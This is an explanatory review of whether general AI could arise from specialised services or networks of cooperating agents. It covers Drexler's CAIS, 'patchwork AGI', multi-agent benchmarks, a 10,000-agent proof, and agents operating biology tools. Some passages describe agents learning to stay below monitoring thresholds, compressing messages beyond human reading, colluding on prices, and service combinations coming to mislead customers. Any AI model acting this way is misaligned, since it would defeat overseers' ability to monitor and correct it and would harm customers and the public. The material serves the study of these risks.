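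Looking up a task's neighbours on the map takes no understanding, which partly answers the objection that an orchestrator would already have to be general. But something must still split an unfamiliar project into tasks that can be placed on the map.

Drexler's most striking evidence for specialisation is a translation system from 2017. A managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from thousands, and the experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text without anyone planning it. This is good evidence that dividing up work helps. But the manager and the experts learned together as parts of one model, so the result doesn't show that separately built services would do as well.

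### The risks Drexler expected

Drexler does not think a world of AI services would be safe by default. In the report's chapter on what could go wrong, he regards services as neutral in themselves and expects them to empower criminals and other bad actors in ways nobody has yet imagined. Services could also help to detect and stop such people, but the chapter gives no estimate of which effect would be larger.

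A full set of services could be much more useful to a criminal than one narrow model. It could help a fraudster with the parts of a scam that voice cloning doesn't do, and build any missing tools. It would help less with crimes that depend on scarce materials or manual skill.

Services would also make dangerous agents easier to build. A set of services that can develop any kind of AI can, by definition, develop an agent that changes itself and pursues open-ended goals. Drexler thinks people will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, and hopes defensive services will be ready by then. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why agents would come later than the services, since someone could try to assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. Shah thought long-term planning might be especially hard to build, but could not say exactly why.

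Agent-like behaviour could appear without anyone intending it. Suppose one service sets a shop's prices, another writes its advertisements and a third orders its stock, and the shop keeps any change that raises profits. Together the services might come to mislead customers or squeeze suppliers, as a ruthless owner would, though nobody gave any of them that goal. Drexler says there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that researchers need to study which combinations are risky. People may also build agents on purpose, and Drexler considers those that try to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult problem.

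Other harms come from services that people welcome. Drexler mentions addictive games and messages that developers have tuned to be appealing whether or not they are true. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) connects this with the AI researcher Paul Christiano's concern that AI may be better at objectives that are easy to measure, such as getting people to click on a website, than at vague ones, such as giving them something of value. If so, AI would strengthen whoever benefits from the clicks.

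### General-purpose models changed the economics

The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Single models have since learned to translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, and the most common criticism of CAIS is that Drexler did not foresee this.

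Cost explains much of the change. Suppose a company can train a separate model for each task at $10 million apiece. Alternatively, it can spend $200 million on a general-purpose model and then $1 million to adapt it to each task. For *n* tasks, the costs in millions of dollars are:

separate models = 10*n*

one shared model = 200 + *n*

The shared model is cheaper from the 23rd task onwards. For 100 tasks it costs $300 million, compared with $1 billion for separate models. These figures are invented, but the point holds whenever training from scratch is expensive and adapting a model is cheap.

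Once a company has paid for a general model, it can automate many tasks in quick succession, so progress may be less gradual than Drexler's account of piecemeal automation suggests. Only a few companies can afford the initial investment. A flaw in the general model may turn up in every service built on it.

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* makes the stronger claim that the newest general-purpose models are the best at virtually every task AI can do well, leaving little use for specialised models. This is about right for work with text, but less convincing for protein structures or chess, given specialised systems such as AlphaFold and Stockfish. Smaller specialised models can also be cheaper to run, so companies still have a reason to make them.

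Drexler has replied that general models make it easier to provide specialised services, since a developer can adapt one to a particular job with further training or written instructions. Drexler also says that CAIS was always an account of how people might build general intelligence, not an alternative to it. The reply is fair in that customers still buy translation and programming help as separate services. But if the same general model is behind all of them, their generality comes from the model, and combining them adds much less.

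### One system or many parts

Shah raised a related objection within days of the report's publication. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had repeatedly found that training a whole system on the final result worked better than designing the parts separately. Shah expected services to come first, because systems made of designed parts need less computing power, but he expected a single system trained as a whole to outperform them later at most tasks.

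In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) gave writing those comments as an example of a task that is hard to divide. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. People may also divide tasks badly, because they don't know how the best systems organise their knowledge. And if many services need the same basic abilities, combining the services may be more efficient.

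Drexler accepts that training a system as a whole works well for a single task. But general ability covers many tasks, and knowledge from one often helps with another. Drexler gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which a self-driving car rarely encounters on the road but is common in playgrounds. A separate service with knowledge of how people behave could warn the car. Drexler told Shah by email that a single agent only seems simpler than a set of services because its complexity is hidden inside a box. The agent would still need all the same abilities.

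In the 2018 talk, Drexler wondered what objective could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a robot that plays tennis, and asked, "Why do we think of that as one task?" The report likewise described a single system generalising across all human knowledge as difficult to imagine. Training language models to predict the next piece of text has largely answered his question. A model that gets better at this on every subject learns some chemistry and some Greek together, although controlling the tennis robot requires more than text.

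Combining parts can still work well, as it did for the small orchestrator that Su and colleagues trained. But that system relied on general-purpose models, so it is better evidence for Drexler's point about dividing up work than for the idea that narrow parts can form a general system.

### Would people want agents anyway?

Drexler argues that there is no compelling reason to build an open-ended agent if services can do everything it could. Customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and they don't care whether the system that does it has broader goals.

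Alexander doubts that this would hold. A service that suggests ways to make paperclips might raise a factory's output by 10%, but an agent that could invent entirely new strategies might do far better, and somebody would want that advantage. Ngo expects companies to remove people from decisions to save time. A company has no use for a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on the way another carries it out. It may end up with one combined system instructed to maximise shareholder value.

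Drexler replied to this kind of worry with a deliberately difficult case, a military commander. He thinks commanders would hand over tactical decisions that have to be made quickly. But strategy unfolds more slowly, and people with power don't want to give it up. A commander would rather ask for several plans with different effects on the enemy, civilians and international opinion, and then choose one. The planning system would be a service, and agents could carry out parts of the plan.

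This is plausible for people who already hold power and have time to think. It is less plausible for a company whose competitors have stopped waiting for human approval, or for someone who wants as much money as possible and doesn't mind how an agent makes it. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees that a combined system with an unlimited goal would be dangerous, and considers it more relevant than other threats.

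It is also somewhat unclear what would count as such an agent. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai suggested connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving both access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call this an AGI agent, because people could still read the plan before it was carried out. That difference matters if someone does read the plan, but the owner could easily skip that step.

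### Is the service that fills the gaps already general?

Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack (Alexander's example), have few past cases to learn from. People approach them with common sense, which probably comes from understanding thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that an AI would need broad knowledge for such tasks, and would have to reason across subjects and learn on the job. But Drexler still calls this a service, because it doesn't have to be an agent.

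Ngo has the same concern about whatever combines the services. An overseer would need a broad understanding of the world to combine them for any new task. It might also have to run for a long time to carry out and monitor complicated plans, which would make it hard to keep within limits. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services too. Drexler does say that services that develop other services should delegate to narrower ones. Wei Dai thinks a general-purpose reasoner, once available, would replace many of the narrow services and supersede CAIS.

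In the village archive example, both sides seem partly right. Adapting a handwriting reader to old registers is routine, and a service could do it by following much the same steps every time. Deciphering an unreadable shorthand would take original research, and nobody has shown that a collection of narrow services can do that. Narrow services may therefore be enough to fill small gaps near existing skills, but large gaps seem to need something general.

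Drexler's main claim is that AI could be generally intelligent without being a single agent with its own goals. That could still be true even if the service that fills the gaps is general, because a general service can do one limited job at a time. But Drexler's report doesn't show that this service is narrow, so it doesn't show that narrow parts alone could produce general intelligence.

### Drexler's 2023 reassessment and AI in 2026

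Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and concluded that its overall model still described AI well, although language models were unlike anything foreseen in it. They had weakened the argument that a single general system would be too complex, because one model could now do many things, and they had made general agents easier to build. Drexler still saw little value in such agents but thought people would probably develop them.

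Language models had also made the risks more urgent. A model with no goals of its own could still play the part of a dangerous agent if someone asked it to. Drexler expected harm to come mainly from people, through carelessness, malice or a desire for power.

Drexler's prediction that AI would take over AI research step by step is the one that best fits 2026. In 2023, he could point to language models that produced training data for other models and gave feedback on their answers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and is taking on more of their research. People are still involved, but AI began to speed up the companies' work without a self-improving agent.

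Drexler also expected in 2023 that general-purpose products would use several models, and that the most versatile of these models would work out what people wanted and coordinate the others. ChatGPT already combines models of different sizes, and the orchestrators that Su, Jiang and their colleagues tested assign work to other models. But those orchestrators are language models, so they rely on a kind of general ability that a simple lookup on a map doesn't need.

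The idea of a separate model for every task has held up least well. Biology still has hundreds of specialised models, but in most office work, a few general-purpose models do what Drexler imagined many separate systems doing. The building-management system that can add new specialists also depends on a general-purpose model. It gains a missing ability much faster than it would through Drexler's training services, because the general-purpose model has already done most of the learning.

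## The hypothesis that general ability emerges from many interacting agents

Drexler imagined developers who build services and a system that matches them to tasks. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a less deliberate route. They argue that AGI might first appear in a network of agents that different companies built for different purposes, once those agents start passing work to one another. No agent in this "patchwork AGI" would have general ability, and nobody would need to have planned it.

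Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. They point out that a company comes closer to this standard than any of its employees. Agents could work together towards common aims, like the staff of a firm, or trade as strangers, using prices to decide which work is worth doing.

Tomašev and colleagues say that AGI might arrive this way, but they don't predict that it will. They also say that most safety research has assumed a single system that one developer can test before release.

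### What the hypothesis assumes about agents

Agents gain little from trading work if they are all good at the same things, so their skills have to be uneven and complementary. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models can reason at doctoral level on hard problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Developers add to this unevenness with scaffolding, the instructions, tools and fixed steps they put around a model. For example, scaffolding for tax returns makes an agent better at tax but may make it worse at other work.

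Specialists also have to be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues say that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose a firm has 1,000 jobs a day, 900 of them routine. The best model charges 20 cents a job and a specialist charges 1 cent. The firm would pay $200 a day to give every job to the best model, but only $29 if it used that model for the 100 hard jobs and specialists for the rest. If the best model's price fell to 2 cents, the two bills would be $20 and $11. Specialists would then save the firm only $9 a day, which may not justify the work of maintaining them.

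Agents then need a way to find and hire one another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to use outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to exchange messages. With standards like these, an agent that needs a Portuguese contract translated into English could find a translation agent, agree a price and send the file, without a programmer having connected the two. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as better agents. If agents remain hard to connect, they expect the network to stay sparse and general ability to come later.

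The most worrying assumption is that the network's ability could rise suddenly. This could happen if thousands of agents already had the necessary skills between them and someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at assigning work. The idea has some support, since the combination of three similar language models beat the best of them only after its orchestrator had learned to coordinate them. But all three models could already do most of the tasks in those tests, and a jump from separate specialists to general ability would be far larger.

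### Four agents write a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a report on a company's finances:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
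4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

This is a good example of a composed system, but a weaker example of general ability emerging from parts that lack it. Agent A has to know what a financial report contains, which steps produce one and how to write it up, which is a large part of an analyst's job. The other three agents differ from A mainly in their tools. With a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, A could probably produce the report alone, which would mean it had lacked access to tools rather than skill.

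### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A developer who builds a single AGI can test what it can do, but nobody would own a whole patchwork AGI or be responsible for testing it. Each agent might pass its own safety tests, because the dangerous ability would depend on the connections between agents. That ability might also develop too gradually for an observer to say when it arrived.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups of agents can do, and how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability. They would also look for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

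Suppose a market has 500 agents, and most pairs never interact. In one group of twelve, however, 60 of the 66 possible pairs exchange work every day for months. A monitor should look more closely at that group. But an ordinary bookkeeping business run by agents might produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to test what the twelve could do together.

The criterion must include breadth, since an invoice reader and a translation program can already do together what neither can do alone. A single agent may also fail at a task only because it had less time or fewer tools than the group. Unless evaluators give one agent the same total resources as the group, they may mistake the effect of extra resources for a new ability.

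Agents could also learn to stay just below any fixed limit that triggers an investigation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to keep some of their measures secret and change them, as financial auditors do. Even keeping track of the agents would be hard, because anyone can copy an agent, delete it or restart it under another name.

A patchwork AGI might include people too. A network that sold land surveys could pay someone to walk the fields and take measurements. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help can make the idea trivial, because agents that work with capable people can do a great deal. They would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. If people chose the goals and managed the work, the network would be more like an ordinary company with a lot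 of software.

### Safeguards in the market

Because no single developer would control a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues want to regulate the market in which agents trade. They would put that market in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with a few monitored routes to the internet, the financial system and infrastructure. Each agent would have an identity traceable to a legal owner, and a reputation that affects what work it can get. An agent taking on a risky job would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved badly. Agents that burden others, for example by filling a shared database with near-duplicates, would pay a tax. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Three more layers of protection would supplement these market rules: minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring by people and software, and institutions such as liability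 law and insurance. They doubt that any one layer would be enough, and hope that different layers would fail for different reasons.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a basic conflict in their plan, which is that agents are valuable because they can affect the world outside the sandbox, but every route out also lets harm spread. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid more for certified agents. The rules would bind only agents inside the market, so they would not cover a network that formed by accident on the open internet, the case Tomašev and colleagues consider most important.

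### Do teams of agents outperform a single agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers together.
- Centralised teams had an orchestrator that divided up the work and checked the results.
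- Decentralised teams debated until they reached agreement.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but their members could also message one another.

Kim and colleagues gave each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent, so a team couldn't win simply by doing more work. These are the average scores across the models:

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
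|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams did far better at financial analysis and far worse at planning. Across all six tasks and all four kinds of team, performance fell by an average of 0.3%.

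The financial task resembles the example given by Tomašev and colleagues. Three agents could work at the same time, one studying regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to research the same topics one after another and covered less material.

Planning in Minecraft involves little work that agents can divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked supplies that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The other two used part of a fixed budget and created more messages to read.

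These results support the idea that several agents can do more than a single agent, but only on tasks that divide naturally into parts. A patchwork AGI would also have to handle tasks that don't divide this way.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a task right, because a strong agent has less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stays the same. They present this threshold as a practical rule rather than a law, and two of their results don't fit it. In the office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9% and the best team still did slightly better. In the command-line work, a single agent scored only 34.4%, yet the centralised teams did worse.

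Customer service was a harder test of the rule. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 conversations in which a language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. On average, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent. In the two cases where the 45% rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on its budget in those cases, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write.

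The team had a serious flaw, though. Its orchestrator never received the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it followed the instructions exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. Their result is good evidence that a badly connected team is worse than a single agent, but a better-designed team might have lost by much less.

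Bad connections between agents seem to be common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records from seven popular systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Redesigning the systems improved performance by up to 15.6%, but many failures remained. The failure rates alone don't show that teams are worse than single agents, which also fail at hard tasks. The models tested are also now old.

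### Better coordination or more computing?

The strongest commercial result from this period came from Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns parts of it to other agents. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

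Unlike Kim and colleagues, Anthropic did not give single agents and teams the same computing budget. Its single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. In a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem.

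Yang and Shi describe two studies that took cost into account. In one, a single agent did best or tied at every computing budget except the smallest. In the other, asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer mostly beat automatically designed teams that cost up to ten times as much. Much of the advantage developers report for teams may therefore come from extra computation rather than cooperation.

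Teams can still be useful, because one agent can process only a limited amount of text at once and several agents can search at the same time. Customers may be willing to pay four times as much for an answer that one agent would never have found. But a network that succeeds by using more resources has not necessarily gained a new kind of ability.

Anthropic also had trouble with coordination. Early versions of its system sent out 50 agents to answer simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers fixed this by telling the lead agent how to delegate and how much effort each kind of question needed. People therefore supplied some of the organisation that a patchwork AGI would need to develop for itself.

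### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and expected larger teams to struggle. The number of reasoning steps grew faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to a projected 157 for a team of ten. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The agents proved that it can, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by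 credit controversy* (2026).

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output for the work. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce that much, so using many agents at once made the work much faster. It is harder to say how much the agents gained from working together. If each of 10,000 agents had worked alone with a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the proof, there would still have been about an 86% chance that at least one succeeded.

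OpenAI's agents shared some of what they learned, with people's help. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that staff moved agents from other problems and used Codex, the company's programming tool, to pool insights between groups of agents. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. By the standard of Tomašev and colleagues, this was not a patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense, because people chose the goal and did some of the coordinating.

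The origin of the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins. The proof is correct either way, but if a crucial idea came from outside, the agents had less to discover. Willison adds that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, before their breakthrough in August. So two experts with AI assistants had made major progress in the same area without using 10,000 agents.

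### General-purpose parts

These experiments, like the earlier ones with orchestrators, did not use teams of narrow models, so they are better evidence of when dividing up work helps than of where general ability comes from.

| Experiment | Models inside the agents | Main differences between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nine language models from three companies | Instructions, and in some teams the model |
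| Yang and Shi | One language model per team | Instructions and access to tools |
| Cemri and colleagues | Language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Instructions about their roles |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of model and part of the search |
| OpenAI | One unreleased model | Problem and group |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran on the same advanced model. Agents that run on the same model have learned the same things, so one instructed to act as a programmer could also do a passable job as a tester, and vice versa.

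Kim and colleagues came slightly closer to testing complementary skills when they mixed different models in 13 web research teams. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. But these teams mostly combined strong and weak models rather than models with different specialities, and Kim and colleagues say teams of specialists still need testing.

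The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that a better orchestrator would suddenly transform a network. In centralised teams, a strong model helped more as a worker than as the orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a team of strong models by 42% to 32%. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in their building-management system, where the orchestrator mattered most. A better orchestrator may therefore transform some kinds of work and hardly affect others, perhaps because web research depends heavily on what each worker finds, whereas managing a building depends on choosing the right tools and ordering the steps.

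### Ngo on collective and single AGI

Richard Ngo, who doubted that Drexler's services could divide up every task, has also asked whether a collective AGI would be safer than a single AGI. Ngo's collective consists of many AIs that work together, each of which may already be generally intelligent, so it resembles thousands of copies of one very capable model more than a group of specialised systems. Ngo expects such collectives because anyone who trains an AGI will want to copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Humans dominate chimpanzees for a similar reason, since millions of people could build on one another's knowledge even though no individual was clever enough to take over the world.

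Ngo imagines a collective and a single AGI that can do the same amount of high-level intellectual work, and compares them in four ways:

- People may find a collective easier to understand, because its members have to pass information to one another in a common language. The parts of a single AGI could develop private ways of communicating.
- A collective can reorganise itself more easily. The parts of a single AGI fit together more tightly, which probably makes it more efficient, just as a person with a brain twice the size would probably outperform two ordinary people working together.
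- A single AGI may be easier to retrain with new goals. In a collective, it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. One that tries a new skill may disrupt the others at first, and the poor results could then teach it to stop trying.
- A collective may pursue goals less single-mindedly, because its members want different things. But competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies sometimes does.

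Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that otherwise it is unclear which kind of AGI would be safer.

The point about a common language looks less reassuring now that large groups of agents exist. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or very roughly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all, so people would have to rely on other AI systems for most of it. Limiting how much agents can send might force them to send only what matters, but it would also encourage them to compress their messages until nobody else could understand them.

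Ngo's fourth point applies more strongly to a patchwork AGI than to copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies are likely to have similar aims, which reduces conflict within the group. Agents from rival companies would have different aims, so they might check one another's behaviour. They might also cheat one another, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Economists have found that simple pricing programs can learn to do this.

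### Would one stronger model overtake the network?

A patchwork AGI would matter most if it arrived before a single model became general. But as individual models improve, a network adds less to what they can do alone. Anthropic found a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. Yang and Shi cite several studies in which the benefit of using a team of agents shrank as models improved. They also cite one in which small models failed to collaborate at all, so weak agents may not be able to form a working network in the first place.

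Progress in 2026 has strengthened this objection. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model or agent had come close to the full range of human abilities, and that agents could not complete long tasks. Most models could then handle programming tasks only if they would take a person less than three hours. A year later, the best agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the best general-purpose models already count as Competent AGI, a single model has reached general intelligence before a group of agents by that definition, though not by the stricter one that Tomašev and colleagues use.

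Their account of the network is also out of date. They described large, integrated groups of agents as something for the future, but within a year OpenAI had 10,000 agents working on one problem. The company built that group from copies of its strongest model, not from cheap specialists with different skills. Stronger models had made collectives more useful rather than obsolete, because each copy could do difficult mathematics by itself.

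The patchwork hypothesis remains most plausible where the best general-purpose models still lack abilities that people or specialised systems can supply. A language model can't measure a field, and it doesn't predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. A network of agents could fill such gaps by hiring people and using specialised systems. Its general ability would come mostly from the language models, and the specialists would extend what those models could do.

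## How specialised tools could assist a general system

A general-purpose model can use other programs for abilities it lacks. Specialised AI could extend what such a model can do, as AlphaFold does when a chatbot sends it a protein sequence. It could also speed up the research that produces more general models, for example by improving the chips used to train them. These two effects need separate evidence, because an agent that uses AlphaFold to design a medicine gains a new ability but doesn't get better at building AI.

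### Agents that designed antibody fragments

In *The Virtual Lab*, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University and Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, describe using a team of language-model agents to design new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would attach to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. One agent acted as principal investigator, the scientist who runs a laboratory. Others had instructions to act as a chemist, a computer scientist or a critic. The agents discussed plans in team meetings and did particular jobs in individual ones, and a human researcher gave high-level feedback.

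The agents built a pipeline from existing protein programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and used it to design 92 nanobodies. This took a few days, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*. John Pak's laboratory at Biohub then tested the designs, and two showed particular promise against new strains. Nature published the study in July 2025 (Stanford University, 2025).

Two of the 92 candidates succeeded, a rate of about 2%. That rate is useful for finding medicines because a laboratory can test all 92, but without those tests nobody would have known which two to keep.

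The narrow protein programs made predictions that a language model can't make well by itself. The general-purpose agents chose the programs, wrote the code that joined them and decided what to run. A biologist who could program might have built the same pipeline, perhaps over weeks or months. The result doesn't show how much time the agents saved, because there was no comparison team using the same programs without agents.

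### RAND's test of seven agents

Protein models are hard for non-specialists to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and understood little of the results. A chatbot could explain the terms, but working out what to do with them would have been exhausting. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that this is likely to change over the next few years. Moulange expects people to ask agents their biology questions, and the agents to call on a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

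This would greatly help students and doctors. It would also weaken one reassurance about biological models, that novices can seldom operate them.

In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave two kinds of task to agents built on seven leading language models. In the first, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a job. Many scored at or near 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. Most scores fell to between about 30% and 70% when the question described a research problem and the agent had to work out which function was needed. Some models refused many of these research questions, which lowered their scores, but models that answered nearly all of them also did worse than on the function questions.

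In the second kind of task, the agents had to operate two biological tools. They usually navigated the software and took a sensible approach, but many then failed because of a single mistake, often in handling data. Giving them more biological information didn't reliably help, probably because it didn't address their mistakes.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can manage many of the first steps in using a biological tool and might therefore reduce the expertise a user needs. They are careful about what they did not test:

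| Left out of the test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of the agents' designs | Whether any of the designs would work |
| Several tools used in sequence | Whether agents can complete a realistic project |
| Obtaining and installing the tools | Whether agents can start without an expert's preparation |
| People attempting the same tasks | How much uplift the agents give |
| A person working alongside the agent | Whether the two together would do better |

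The second gap probably matters most for judging what agents could do in practice. As in the invoice pipeline, each extra step is another chance to fail unless the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, so success with one tool does not reliably predict success with several.

The test also had no human comparison, which limits the result. It shows that an agent can do some of a specialist's work, but not whose work the agent would replace. An agent that succeeds half the time doesn't help a specialist who always succeeds, but it helps a lot if the user wouldn't know where to begin.

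### A trial with laboratory novices

Even if an agent operates a protein model well, somebody still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Chan and colleagues describe, which is the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do that work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 laboratory novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other also had the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

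Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). By the usual definition, the uplift was slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points. But if one more participant with a language model had finished, the two rates would have been almost identical.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although a benefit is more likely than not.

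The difference between the groups is clearer when partial progress is counted. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the comparison group got that far. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner on one basic task. The models seem to have helped people get started more than finish. They were good at producing instructions for a routine procedure but much worse at tasks that needed exact technical details, which they often got wrong.

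Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. That makes sense if the difficulty was manual technique, because a beginner can copy a movement more easily from a video than from text.

Language models helped far more in the computer-based study, where they made novices about four times as accurate. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) adds that those novices also beat human experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

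Neither study gave people an agent that could run specialised biological models for them. Newer language models would probably get more of the technical details of laboratory work right, but only another trial would show how much that would help someone who struggled with the manual work.

### What tests of separate parts can miss

Developers usually test a language model by itself, and the Global Risk Index rated biological tools one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, argues that both approaches can miss what happens when an agent operates the tool. A language model may know which protein model to use but be unable to make the prediction itself. The protein model can make the prediction but is of little use to someone who can't prepare its input. An agent that prepares the input and runs the protein model can overcome both limitations.

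An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a protein model gives the right answer 90% of the time when its user enters the right data and reads the output properly. Suppose also that a beginner does both 10% of the time, and an agent does both 70% of the time.

| What the evaluator tests | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Agent without the protein model | 5% |
| Beginner with the protein model | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% |
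| Agent operating the protein model for a beginner | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% |

An evaluator who tested only the agent, or only a beginner using the protein model, would conclude that beginners get little help. Adding the two scores, 5% and 9%, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the total is only 14%. The combination's performance depends on how well the agent does the one thing the beginner can't.

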